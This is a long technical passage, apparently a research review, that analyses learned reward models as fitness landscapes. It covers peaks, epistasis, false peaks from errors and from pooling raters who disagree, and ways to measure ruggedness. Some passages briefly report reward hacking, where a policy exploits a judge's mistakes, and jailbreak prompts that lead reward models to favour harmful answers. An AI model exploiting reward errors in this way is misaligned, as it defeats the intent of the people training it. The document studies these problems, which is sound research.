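Peaks get closer to the average height as N grows because each candidate's height is an average of N contributions. If each contribution is a random number between 0 and 1, the average height is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.289/√N, so nearly all candidates are close to 0.5 when N is large. A peak only has to be higher than its N neighbours, and the best of N + 1 random draws is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This number grows too slowly to make up for the shrinking standard deviation.

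| Features (N) | Average height of a peak | Share of candidates below an average peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 99.9% |

The global peak stays at about 0.8 because it is the best of 2^N candidates. With 100 features, a typical peak therefore achieves less than a quarter of the possible improvement over an average candidate, even though it beats 99 per cent of all candidates.

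Ruggedness alone does not cause this. Drawing each height at random between 0 and 1, instead of averaging N contributions, leaves the expected number of peaks unchanged, but Srivastava and colleagues give their average height as (N + 1)/(N + 2). That rises from 0.92 for ten features to 0.99 for a hundred. How much a trapped search loses therefore depends on how the scores are distributed as well as on how many peaks there are.

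### Judging ruggedness by where searches end

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that none of the usual measures, including the number of peaks and the size of their basins, reliably shows how hard a landscape is to climb. They propose measuring the result directly, with what they call navigational ruggedness:

R = 1 − Σ P(peak) · h(peak)

The sum runs over all peaks. P is the probability that a walk ends at a given peak, and h is that peak's height divided by the global peak's height. R is 0 if every walk reaches the global peak. For the eight answers, R is 0.125 for a random uphill walk (1 − 0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 0.75) and 0.0625 for a greedy walk.

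The researchers tested the measure on several kinds of artificial landscape with four features and four settings each. For most kinds, the number of peaks correlated only weakly with R. The average height of the peaks was misleading too. It made Rough Mount Fuji landscapes look harder than they were, because walks tend to find the highest peaks there. It made another landscape, designed to have low peaks with large basins, look easier than it was.

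Judging a search by its results is sensible, but the formula needs care for learned rewards because it uses ratios of heights, and comparisons determine only differences. Adding 10 to all eight scores would lower R for the random walk from 0.125 to 0.036 without changing the preferences. Setting the lowest score to 0 first, as the researchers did for most of their landscapes, removes the ambiguity but makes R depend on the worst answer included.

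R also ignores time. It is 0 for every landscape with a single peak, however long the climb takes.

### Slow climbs without extra peaks

Simple sign epistasis can slow a climb by adding detours, even when there is only one peak. In the earlier simple sign example, an editor starting from the casual, plain answer (0) can reach the peak (5) in one step by making the content technical. But if the editor makes the tone formal first (2), the uphill route takes three steps, because the editor must then make the content technical (3) and change the tone back to casual. A random uphill walk takes this detour half the time.

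Ribeca and colleagues looked for the same effect in measured landscapes of four mutations. Accessible routes were about 0.12 steps longer on average where the share of simple sign squares was 10 percentage points higher, but shorter where the share of reciprocal squares was higher by a similar amount. The increase in length is small, but four mutations leave little room for long detours.

The delay can grow very quickly with the number of features, N. Kaznatcheev adapted a result from the study of linear programming to show this for random uphill walks on some landscapes without any reciprocal sign epistasis. These landscapes have only one peak, and a direct uphill route of at most N steps leads to it from every starting point. Yet a random uphill walk from a random starting point will almost certainly take at least e^(c·N^(1/3)) steps, where c is a positive constant. This grows faster than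 any power of N.

In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), Kaznatcheev constructs single-peaked landscapes on which the number of steps in a greedy walk grows exponentially with the number of features. With six features, the walk takes 14 steps where two would be enough. With 120 features, at one step per second, it would take longer than the age of the universe.

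In these landscapes a better choice of steps would solve the problem, but some NK landscapes with K = 2 have starting points from which every uphill route to any peak is exponentially long. Kaznatcheev also proves that no efficient method of any kind can find a peak in every such landscape, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

These landscapes were constructed as worst cases. Srivastava and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature, or occur there at all. In the enzyme landscape, the shortest accessible route to a high peak was only 0.6 steps longer on average than the shortest possible one. There is also no evidence that rewards learned from human preferences contain routes as long as those in the constructed landscapes.

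When a search's score levels off, the search may be trapped at a peak or still climbing slowly. It is still climbing if some single change would improve the answer. Kaznatcheev shows that on hard landscapes the advantage of the best available change cannot shrink exponentially fast, so small gains continue for a very long time.

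## What happens to the peaks when the reward is learned from comparisons?

The examples so far used known heights, but a reward model has to estimate them from people's choices. The learned heights may be on a different scale from the raters' own. They also contain errors and combine the choices of people who disagree. A change of scale leaves every peak where it was, but errors and disagreement can both add peaks.

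### Stretching the scores does not move the peaks

Peaks depend only on which of two neighbours scores higher. Applying any increasing function to the scores keeps their order, so it does not change the peaks, the sign epistasis, or any uphill or greedy walk.

Stretching does change the size of the interactions, which can mislead anyone who measures them. Suppose an answer has ten features, each worth 2 points, with no interactions. There is one peak, and the correlation of effects, γ, is 1. Now replace every score with its exponential. Each feature multiplies the score by e², so its effect in points depends on which other features are present, and γ falls to 1/cosh(2), or 0.27. The formula for Gaussian landscapes would predict about 53 peaks at that value, but there is still only one. It fails because the stretched heights are far from normally distributed. The scale also matters for training,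 since the KL-penalised objective turns differences in reward into ratios of probability.

Biologists say that a landscape has global epistasis when a single increasing function has transformed all its heights. Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023), in *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis*, tested whether training with the Bradley-Terry loss can recover the original heights. Their work is relevant here because it applies the loss used for reward models to NK landscapes.

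They generated a landscape with eight features, which has 256 candidates. Each feature interacts with one other (K = 1 in the usual count, though the paper gives K as 2 because it counts the feature itself). They replaced each height f with exp(10f), which made a few candidates much higher than the rest and created apparent three-way interactions that the original did not have. They then trained a small neural network on all pairs of candidates, telling it only which of the two was higher. The network's scores matched the original heights almost perfectly, up to a shift and a change of units.

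Any network that ranks all 256 candidates correctly must have the right peaks. Recovering the original heights as well is more surprising, because many other sets of heights give the same ranking. Brookes and colleagues found the same result with other distortions and other values of K, but they have no theory that predicts when this will happen.

A second test is closer to practice, where a reward model is trained on only a tiny fraction of possible answers. The researchers used ten features and trained networks on 256 of the 1,024 candidates, with three kinds of distortion at 20 strengths each. They compared the Bradley-Terry loss with squared error, which is the usual choice in biology and fits the measured numbers directly. As the distortion grew more complicated, networks trained with squared error ranked the candidates less accurately. Networks trained with the Bradley-Terry loss often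 ranked them almost perfectly.

The Bradley-Terry loss also did better when the researchers added random noise to the heights. It did slightly worse in a test designed to be hard for it, where the true heights took only two values and noise alone determined the order within each group.

The last test used FLIP, a benchmark of 15 prediction tasks based on protein measurements. With the same network, the Bradley-Terry loss gave a higher rank correlation than squared error on 14 of the 15 tasks. On one heat-stability task, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.45. The results were less consistent for the best proteins, which matter most to a hill-climbing search. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the network identified more of the top tenth on 11 tasks and less of it on four.

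These results are good evidence that learning from comparisons works well when the scale is unknown. They are weaker evidence about peaks, because the researchers did not count peaks, and a ranking that is good overall can still put many neighbours in the wrong order. In the simulations without noise, the higher candidate also won every comparison, whereas human raters sometimes choose the lower one.

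### Detecting interactions from rankings alone

Peaks depend only on order, so researchers can look for them in people's choices without fitting a reward. *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data* (Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues, 2017) shows which rankings prove that features interact.

Four answers that differ in tone and content can be ranked in 24 ways, and 16 of these rankings prove epistasis. Eight of the 16 have reciprocal sign epistasis and eight have only the simple kind. A complete ranking isn't always necessary. Suppose raters prefer the formal version of a plain answer and the casual version of a technical one. Adding the two inequalities gives

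f(formal, plain) + f(casual, technical) > f(casual, plain) + f(formal, technical)

so ε is negative whatever the scores are. Proving reciprocal sign epistasis takes four comparisons, since both high corners of the square must beat both low ones.

With three features there are eight possible answers, each even or odd according to how many of the features it has. A ranking of the eight from best to worst proves a three-way interaction if, at every point down the list, there have been at least as many even answers as odd ones, or at every point at least as many odd as even. In the first case, each even answer can be paired with a different odd answer ranked below it, so the even answers have a higher total score. Without a three-way interaction, the two totals would be equal.

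The earlier table in which a worked example provided a way around the dip gives the sequence e o e e o e o o, which passes the test. The ranking alone therefore proves that the interaction between tone and content changes when the answer includes an example. About 40 per cent of all possible rankings of eight answers prove a three-way interaction in this way. For an interaction among all n features, the share is 2/(2^(n−1) + 1), which is only 0.4 per cent for ten features.

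An interaction can be present even if the ranking fails the test for it. Crona and colleagues compared the two methods on data for three HIV mutations. T-tests on the fitness measurements found 17 interactions, and the ranking alone revealed 11 of them. *The geometry of partial fitness orders* (Lienkaemper, Lamberti and colleagues, 2018) gives an efficient way to find interactions when only some of the comparisons are available.

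The same approach could test whether human preferences have a suspected second peak. With ten features, raters would have to compare the answer at the suspected peak with each of its ten neighbours, enough times to make each result clear. Finding all the peaks would require comparing all 5,120 neighbouring pairs. *Higher order epistasis and fitness peaks* studies such maps for four features and finds that maps with many peaks usually have complicated interactions. Of the distinct maps with six or more peaks, 81 per cent imply a four-way interaction, compared with about 9 per cent of all maps.

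### How errors create false peaks

Suppose raters' preferences depend on N features that don't interact. An answer that differs from the best one in d features is worth d · D less, so the best answer is the only peak. Suppose also that the learned score of each answer includes an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s.

Take an answer at distance d whose error is x · s. It has d neighbours that are one step closer to the best answer and truly worth D more. To score higher than one of these, its own error must exceed the neighbour's by more than D, which has probability Φ(x − D/s). The other N − d neighbours are truly worth D less, and it scores higher than each of them with probability Φ(x + D/s). Averaging over x gives the chance that the answer is a peak of the learned reward:

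P(peak at distance d) = ∫ φ(x) · Φ(x − D/s)^d · Φ(x + D/s)^(N−d) dx

Adding this up over all 2^N answers gives

expected peaks = ∫ φ(x) · [Φ(x − D/s) + Φ(x + D/s)]^N dx

The ratio D/s also determines how often the learned reward puts two neighbours in the right order, which is Φ(D/(s√2)).

| D/s | Neighbours in the right order | Expected peaks, 10 features | Expected peaks, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
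| 0 | 50% | 93 | 49,932 |
| 1 | 76% | 41 | about 14,900 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.5 | 45 |

In the first row the learned reward is pure noise, which is the House-of-Cards model. At D/s = 1 with ten features, the truly best answer is a peak of the learned reward only 32 per cent of the time, and nearly all of its 41 peaks are false.

The last row shows that a learned reward can be accurate overall and still have many extra peaks. With 20 features, the learned scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, yet the reward has 45 peaks instead of one. With 30 features, it has about 13,000. The number of peaks grows because each extra feature doubles the number of answers, while the chance that errors turn any given answer into a peak falls by less than half.

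Most of these peaks are poor answers. In the case with 45 peaks, the average peak differs from the best answer in 8 of the 20 features, compared with 10 for a random answer. A search may still avoid the poor peaks. This landscape is the Rough Mount Fuji model with errors in place of genuine bumps. Li and Zhang found that uphill walks on such landscapes usually reach high peaks if the slope is steep enough.

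The shape of the errors matters as well as their size. *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* (2012) also uses normally distributed bumps, to judge how rugged measured landscapes are. Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2014), in *Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes*, used the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail and gives an exact formula:

P(peak at distance d) = 1 / (1 + d · e^c + (N − d) · e^(−c))

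Here c is D divided by the scale of the Gumbel distribution, so D/s = 3 corresponds to c = 3.85. With ten features, the expected number of peaks is then 5.8, compared with 1.5 for normal errors of the same standard deviation. A reward model that badly overrates a few answers could therefore have more false peaks than we would expect from its typical error.

### Smooth errors create fewer false peaks

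Errors would be close to independent if developers estimated each answer's score only from its own comparisons, but this quickly becomes impractical. When choices are nearly even, a score estimated from n comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√n. If a feature is worth 0.5, reaching D/s = 3 takes about 144 comparisons per answer. With 20 features, developers would need about 75 million comparisons, even with each one counting toward two answers.

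A reward model needs far fewer comparisons because it generalises from one answer to similar ones, and its errors generalise too. If it overrates an answer because of its confident tone, it probably overrates neighbouring answers with that tone by a similar amount, so the errors largely cancel when one compares these answers.

To see how much this helps, suppose the errors of two neighbours have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation between answers k features apart is ρ^k. The expected number of peaks becomes

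∫ φ(x) · [Φ(ax − b) + Φ(ax + b)]^N dx

with a = √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) and b = D/(s√(1 − ρ²)). The next table uses D/s = 1 throughout, so the errors on individual answers are just as large in every row.

| Correlation of neighbours' errors (ρ) | Expected peaks, 10 features | Expected peaks, 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | about 14,900 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | about 430 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

A smooth reward keeps a search from getting stuck on the way up, but its peak can still be in the wrong place. Suppose raters want short answers but the reward model gives a fixed bonus for length. If the answer's features don't interact, the learned reward has a single peak, and that peak is false because the answer there is long.

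Fitting a landscape can also remove real peaks. Otwinowski and Plotkin (2014), in *Inferring fitness landscapes by regression produces biased estimates of epistasis*, simulated landscapes with 20 features and fitted models that allowed for interactions between pairs of features but not larger groups. When three-way interactions accounted for half the variation in the true landscape, the fitted landscape had far too few peaks and too little sign epistasis, even when fitted to 5,000 randomly chosen candidates. The model missed many of the peaks because it could not represent the interactions that caused them.

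In another simulation, the true landscape had only pairwise interactions, so the model could in principle represent it exactly. This time the data covered only one candidate and the 210 others within two changes of it. The researchers also added a penalty on large coefficients, a standard protection against overfitting. With a moderate penalty, the fitted landscape had too many peaks because the model made large errors on candidates far from the data. With a heavier penalty, the landscape had too few peaks.

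Preference data are local in a similar way. The answers that raters compare usually come from one model or a few similar ones, and training then moves the policy towards answers that were rare among them. False peaks from extrapolation would be most likely among those rare answers. Tests on held-out data may not reveal these peaks. In Otwinowski and Plotkin's simulations, some fits that looked accurate in cross-validation poorly predicted candidates only one or two changes away from the data.

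The review *How far can you go?* finds the same two effects in protein research, where measurement error makes landscapes look more rugged than they are and sparse sampling makes them look smoother. Otwinowski and Plotkin fitted simple regressions to measured heights, whereas a reward model is a large network fitted to choices. Their results are a reason to expect distortion, but we can't predict from them whether a reward model will have too many peaks or too few.

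### Pooling raters who disagree

A learned reward can also have several peaks even when it fits the data without error. Suppose half the raters (group A) want formal, technical answers and the other half (group B) want casual, plain ones. Each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and each group values the four possible answers as follows.

| Answer | Group A | Group B | Average | Learned reward |
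|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, plain (00) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Casual, technical (01) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Formal, plain (10) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Formal, technical (11) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

Each group has a single peak, and any one-feature change towards it is an improvement. In a comparison of 11 with 01, group A chooses 11 with probability σ(0.8) (69 per cent) and group B with probability σ(−0.2) (45 per cent). In the pooled data, 11 therefore beats 01 by 57 per cent to 43. By symmetry, 00 beats 01 by the same margin, and both 11 and 00 also beat 10. The learned reward in the last column reproduces the pooled percentages exactly and has two peaks, 11 and 00.

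The second peak appears because the groups' opposite preferences cancel out. Group A values formality more when the answer is more technical, and group B values casualness more when the answer is plainer. In the average, neither formality nor technical content has any overall value, so only the interaction between them is left. When two groups are exact opposites, even a slight interaction is enough to create two peaks. If both groups valued the mixed answers at 0.6 instead of 0.2, those would become the peaks. With the values in the table, both peaks remain even when the groups differ in size, as long as the smaller group makes up more than about a fifth of the raters.

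The result depends on raters sometimes choosing the answer they like less. If everyone always chose the answer they preferred, every comparison in the example would end in a tie. Raters in group A choose their less preferred answer more often when comparing 01 with 00 than when comparing 11 with 01, and how often they do so indicates how strong their preferences are.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. It proves that with unlimited data on random pairs, the learned reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability of being preferred to another answer. The name comes from a voting rule, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes as favouring broadly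 acceptable answers over answers with intense support.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. Otherwise the two can differ, and no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

Borda counts can create false peaks even when neither group's preferences contain any interaction. Suppose there are ten optional features, and each adds 0.2 to an answer's value for half the raters and subtracts 1 for the other half. Each feature lowers the average value by 0.4, so the best answer on average has none. When raters compare neighbouring answers, they choose the one with fewer features 59 per cent of the time.

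If raters compare random pairs, however, the learned reward has eleven peaks, and the best answer is not one of them. The peaks are the ten answers with exactly one feature and the answer with all ten.

| Number of features | Share of comparisons won against a random answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.7% |
| 1 | 63.3% |
| 9 | 36.7% |
| 10 | 37.3% |

The peak at ten arises because a random answer has about five features. Raters who dislike the features already reject an answer with nine of them almost every time, so adding a tenth loses it few votes. Raters who like the features still vote for it more often when it has the tenth, so the answer gains slightly overall. Adding the first feature also gains votes, for the same reason.

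If raters compared only neighbours, the learned reward would have a single peak, at the right answer. The choice of pairs can therefore change the number of peaks, even with unlimited data and the same raters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in a real dataset. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and the other half by how harmless they were, but the reward model's training data did not show which criterion they had used. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one on 52 per cent of these prompts. The figure was 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25 per cent for one trained on both.

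The study did not test for peaks, but two seem plausible for a dangerous request. One is a full answer, which is helpful, and the other is a clear refusal, which is harmless. A partial answer may be neither helpful nor harmless.

To detect such conflicts, the researchers trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. Differences between answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 77 per cent for one trained on the harmlessness data, and only 53 per cent for one trained on both. A low share suggests that disagreement may have shaped the reward, but it doesn't show whether the disagreement added any peaks.

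Pooled comparisons may not reveal that there are two groups. In the example with groups A and B, a single population that mildly prefers matching tone and content would produce the same percentages. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot in general identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more are needed.

Suppose raters ranked 11, 01 and 00 by picking the best answer and then the better of the other two. Among those who put 11 first, 57 per cent would put 00 second if the population were uniform, but only 51 per cent if there were two groups. The distinction matters because a uniform population really would have two peaks, whereas with two groups each peak is the worst answer for half the raters.

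## How rugged are actual reward models?

Only measurement can show how often errors and disagreement add peaks to the reward models that developers use. We found no published measurement of epistasis, peak density or autocorrelation in a reward model or a language-model judge (a language model instructed to grade answers). Such measurements would require fairly few resources, and several studies have measured related properties.

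### Scoring an answer with and without two edits

*Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* (2013) describes how biologists can measure epistasis locally. For every pair of sites in a sequence and every pair of letters at each site, they score the four combinations and classify the resulting square by its type of epistasis.

The same can be done with answers. Take one answer and two edits that can be made separately, such as adding a worked example and adding a caveat. Then score the original, each edit alone and both together. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

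| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 |
| With example | 1.6 |
| With caveat | 1.3 |
| With both | 0.9 |

Adding the example raises the reward of the original by 0.6 but lowers the reward of the version with the caveat by 0.4. Adding the caveat raises the reward of the original by 0.3 but lowers the reward of the version with the example by 0.7. Both effects change sign, so the square has reciprocal sign epistasis, and ε is 0.9 + 1.0 − 1.6 − 1.3 = −1.0.

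The correlation of effects, γ, is the average product of each edit's two effects divided by the average squared effect. The products here are −0.24 and −0.21, which average −0.225. The four squared effects average 0.275, so γ for this square is −0.225/0.275, or −0.82. A single square means little, so both averages should be taken over many squares before one is divided by the other. If a second square had no interaction, with one edit always adding 0.8 and the other always adding 0.5, the pooled γ for the two squares would be 0.31.

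The squares should start from many different answers to the same prompt, because each prompt has its own landscape. If 6 per cent of squares are reciprocal, a random sample of 1,000 would estimate that share with a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. Recording which pairs of edits interact would also show whether most interactions involve a few features, which strongly affects the number of peaks.

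### Choosing the edits

Text has no natural smallest step like the change of one letter in a gene. Changing one word often leaves an answer's meaning unchanged or makes the sentence ungrammatical. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that even distance between texts is hard to define for language models.

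The choice of neighbours can determine whether a peak exists, as in the earlier example of changing tone and content together. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), a language model proposes changes to the set-up of a personal AI system. One proposal can alter the prompt, a tool description and other settings together, so which candidates are neighbours depends on what the model proposes. For reward models, it would make sense to measure γ separately for small edits and for larger rewrites.

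Edits to text also have side effects. *RATE* (2024) estimates how one attribute of an answer affects its reward by using a language model to rewrite the answer. A rewrite meant to change only the sentiment may also change the grammar or tone. *RATE* therefore makes a second rewrite that reverses the first and compares the two rewritten texts, which cancels much of the unwanted change. In the four-score test, all four versions should likewise go through the same number of rewrites.

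An edit can change more than the feature it is meant to test. Adding a worked example or a caveat also lengthens an answer, so an apparent interaction between them may be a preference for moderate length. Repeating the test with additions of different lengths would help distinguish an interaction from a length preference.

Researchers should also choose the edits before seeing the scores, because testing only edits that improve an answer would make a reward look more rugged than it is. *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* found that the ruggedness of measured landscapes depended on whether the chosen mutations were beneficial or harmful. In the House-of-Cards model, two-thirds of all squares have sign epistasis, but the share rises to three-quarters among squares where each change improves the starting point. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under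 Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) reports 70 to 90 per cent in simulations with selected mutations.

### Noise that looks like epistasis

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a language-model judge may not. Both can have another kind of noise, because they may give slightly different scores to different wordings of the same caveat.

Suppose two edits do not interact at all. Let D be the typical (root-mean-square) effect of an edit, and let each version's score include an independent wording error with standard deviation s. The errors add 2s² to the average squared effect but nothing to the average product, so the measured value is

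γ = D² / (D² + 2s²)

If s is 35% of D, γ comes out at 0.8 instead of 1. If the effects are also normally distributed, the squares will seem to have as much sign epistasis as a Gaussian landscape with a γ of 0.8. With ten features, that Gaussian landscape has six or seven peaks, but these features produce only one.

Averaging the scores of eight paraphrases of each version would raise the measured γ to 0.97. The differences between the paraphrases' scores can also be used to estimate s and correct for the remaining error. These wording errors count as noise only when the candidates are kinds of answer rather than exact texts. For someone who edits single words, they are real bumps in the reward.

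*Framing Matters* (2026) uses a similar control to study decisions by language models. It compares how often a decision flips when a problem is reframed with how often it flips when the problem is only paraphrased. Value-laden narration flipped decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, and showing a different slice of time flipped them 9 points more often. Vivid narration also flipped decisions, but no more often than paraphrasing did, so without the control it would have seemed to have an effect.

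A permutation test can check whether an interaction is consistent. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., 2026) uses one to test whether a change in wording systematically lowers a reward model's confidence in the better answer. The test takes the change in confidence for each pair of answers and repeatedly flips the signs of these changes at random. If the random versions rarely give an effect as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The same test would work on the values of ε for one pair of edits across many prompts. It would miss interactions that are positive for some prompts and negative for others, so one should also compare the spread of ε with the spread that wording alone produces.

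### Signs of interaction in judges and prompts

The closest published result is about language models acting as jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) varied how emotional a defendant's statement was, how much remorse it expressed and how well the defendant's background matched the juror's. In a regression with interaction terms, emotion and remorse mostly had negative coefficients on their own, while the term for all three factors together was positive. Emotion or remorse alone could make the simulated jurors less lenient, but all three together made them more lenient.

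This resembles reciprocal sign epistasis, but regression coefficients summarise many cases, and the study warns against reading them as independent causal effects. Classifying the interaction would require the score of each combination.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found another kind of dependence on context in seven language-model judges. Unfavourable surface cues consistently lowered the scores, while most favourable cues had little effect and two kinds also lowered the scores. The effects varied with the subject of the task, but this variation is not evidence that the landscape for any one prompt is rugged.

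Some scores used to guide searches over text seem to have several peaks. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) shortened prompts by greedy hill climbing and found that final performance depended on the order in which it tried removing parts. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) found many local optima with similar scores among programs written by language models. Both studies scored text by how well it performed a task rather than with a learned reward, which could be smoother or rougher.

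Another way to measure ruggedness is autocorrelation. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) describes taking a walk that moves to a random neighbour at each step, then calculating the correlation between heights one step apart. A value near 1 indicates a smooth landscape, and a value near 0 indicates a rugged one.

This measure is less informative about peaks than it seems. With a hundred yes/no features and no interactions, the autocorrelation is 0.98. If the reward depends only on random interactions between pairs of features, the autocorrelation is still 0.96, although such a landscape has at least two peaks and usually a great many.

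*SAGE* (2026) estimated the autocorrelation of task accuracy across sets of 58 to 96 prompts. It measured the distance between prompts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The standard estimator can produce spurious negative values when prompts cluster by strategy, so the study fitted a curve that cannot go below zero. Answers might also cluster, for example into refusals and full replies, so an estimate for a reward model would need similar care.

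### What rewording tests measure

There is much more evidence on how reward models react to changes that should not matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes, including paraphrases, typos and extra punctuation, to pairs of answers with a known winner. It tested ten leading reward models and found that accuracy fell substantially. In one case, swapping the answer formats of mathematical solutions reduced accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

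The researchers trained a reward model in the standard way, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 93.6 to 78.3 per cent across all the changes. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on chat and 11.8 on safety questions. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning slightly.

These figures are net losses, so the share of judgements that flipped may be larger. On chat, it lies between 5 and about 18 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if paraphrasing never corrected a wrong judgement. It would be about 18 per cent if paraphrasing corrected all of the 6.4 per cent that were wrong at first, because another 11.4 per cent must then have gone from right to wrong.

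A flip shows that wording changed the scores by more than the gap between the two answers, so the wording error, s, can be large enough to distort a four-score test. But flips don't require features to interact. A reward that gave a large fixed bonus for certain words would flip many judgements under paraphrase and could still have a single peak.

Some reward models are much less sensitive to wording. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Rephrasing solutions or changing their verbosity moved the scores of two such models by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of samples. One of the two also kept giving high scores when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, so its reward stayed flat where it should have fallen steeply.

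Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, found that random perturbation could uncover bad answers scored too high but failed to uncover good answers scored too low. A four-score test with random edits might miss similar errors.

### Do rewording tests predict the results of training?

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models with ten kinds of change to their inputs. Replacing key words in the answers with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 of the models on chat. Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the better answer, so it can fall even when the ranking stays the same.

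They then tested whether such weaknesses affect training. They chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk according to the audit, and used each to train two policies with PPO, one on clean data and the other on data with the same kinds of changes. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts, and the second policy's win rate against the first measured how well training withstood the changes.

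The change in a reward model's accuracy barely predicted this win rate. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.261 and not statistically significant (p = 0.47). The loss of confidence predicted the win rate much better, with a correlation of −0.881.

With only ten reward models, the true correlation in the first result could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5, so the result doesn't rule out a useful relationship. The second correlation may be inflated because the researchers deliberately picked reward models from the two ends of the risk scale. Confidence is still reasonable to measure, because the size of score gaps affects training and accuracy doesn't reflect it. Neither measure shows whether the policies encountered a second peak.

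### Why sharpness is different from ruggedness

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured local steepness directly, in a reward for images. Images suit this because their pixel values can change by tiny amounts. The researchers define sharpness as the average drop from an image's reward to the lowest reward nearby:

S₁ = average of [r(x) − lowest r within distance ρ of x]

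They estimate the lowest value by taking one step of length ρ in the direction where the reward falls fastest. For small ρ, S₁ is therefore roughly ρ times the slope.

Kim and Sim fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the learned reward HPSv2 and tracked sharpness, meaning how steep the reward was around the generated images. They used two other learned rewards, PickScore and ImageReward, as stand-ins for human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so images tended to score lower on both as sharpness increased during training.

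The correlations come from a single training set-up and may arise only because both quantities drifted as training went on. The study's small human evaluation, with 17 raters, tested a proposed remedy rather than the link between sharpness and preference.

Ackermann and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such a link. If the true rewards of two similar answers can differ by at most 1, but their learned rewards differ by more than 3, the learned reward must be wrong about that pair. They prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs, the larger the minimum error in the reward model's predicted choices. The proof assumes continuous outputs, whereas text is discrete. But in one experiment with a language-model judge, the training objective became steeper just as the policy began to exploit the judge's mistakes.

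Steepness and the number of peaks can vary independently. Multiplying every score by ten makes a reward ten times as steep but doesn't move its peaks or change γ. On the interval from 0 to 1, the reward 5x is steep everywhere and has one peak, at x = 1. The reward 0.1 · (1 − cos 6πx) is always less than half as steep but has three peaks.

Peaks in a learned reward can also be wide. Tiwari and colleagues found that the high-reward region around artificial inputs to a small process reward model had 2.2 times the volume of the region around random ones. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover regions where the reward is flat but wrong, so a search for steep places could miss a broad false peak.

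## Do peaks in the reward trap a policy trained by gradient ascent?

Training shifts probability among all the possible answers, so whether peaks in the reward trap the policy depends on how freely those probabilities can move. This differs from editing one answer step by step, where peaks can stop progress.

Suppose, for example, that a formal, technical answer (11) scores 1, a casual, plain answer (00) scores 0.8, and the two mixed answers (10 and 01) score 0. Both 11 and 00 are peaks, and 11 is the global peak.

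### A separate probability for every answer

The expected reward J is the sum of each answer's probability times its score. In the example,

J = π(11) + 0.8 · π(00)

The average reward is linear in the probabilities. A policy that always gives 00 earns 0.8 on average. If it gives 11 instead 1 per cent of the time, it earns 0.802. It can make this change without producing any mixed answers, so the low scores between the peaks don't matter. This space has no inferior local maxima, meaning policies that no small change can improve even though a better policy exists. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, make the same point about a nearly identical example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0.

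A KL penalty does not change this conclusion. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states that subtracting the penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the policy. A concave objective rises all the way along the straight line from any policy to the best one, so the penalty moves the maximum without adding another.

The same work warns that concavity over distributions does not carry over to the weights of a network, which are what training actually adjusts. The simplest case is a softmax policy with one parameter θ per answer, where each answer's probability is proportional to exp θ. The objective is no longer concave, but it still has no trap. The slope for each parameter is

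∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − J)

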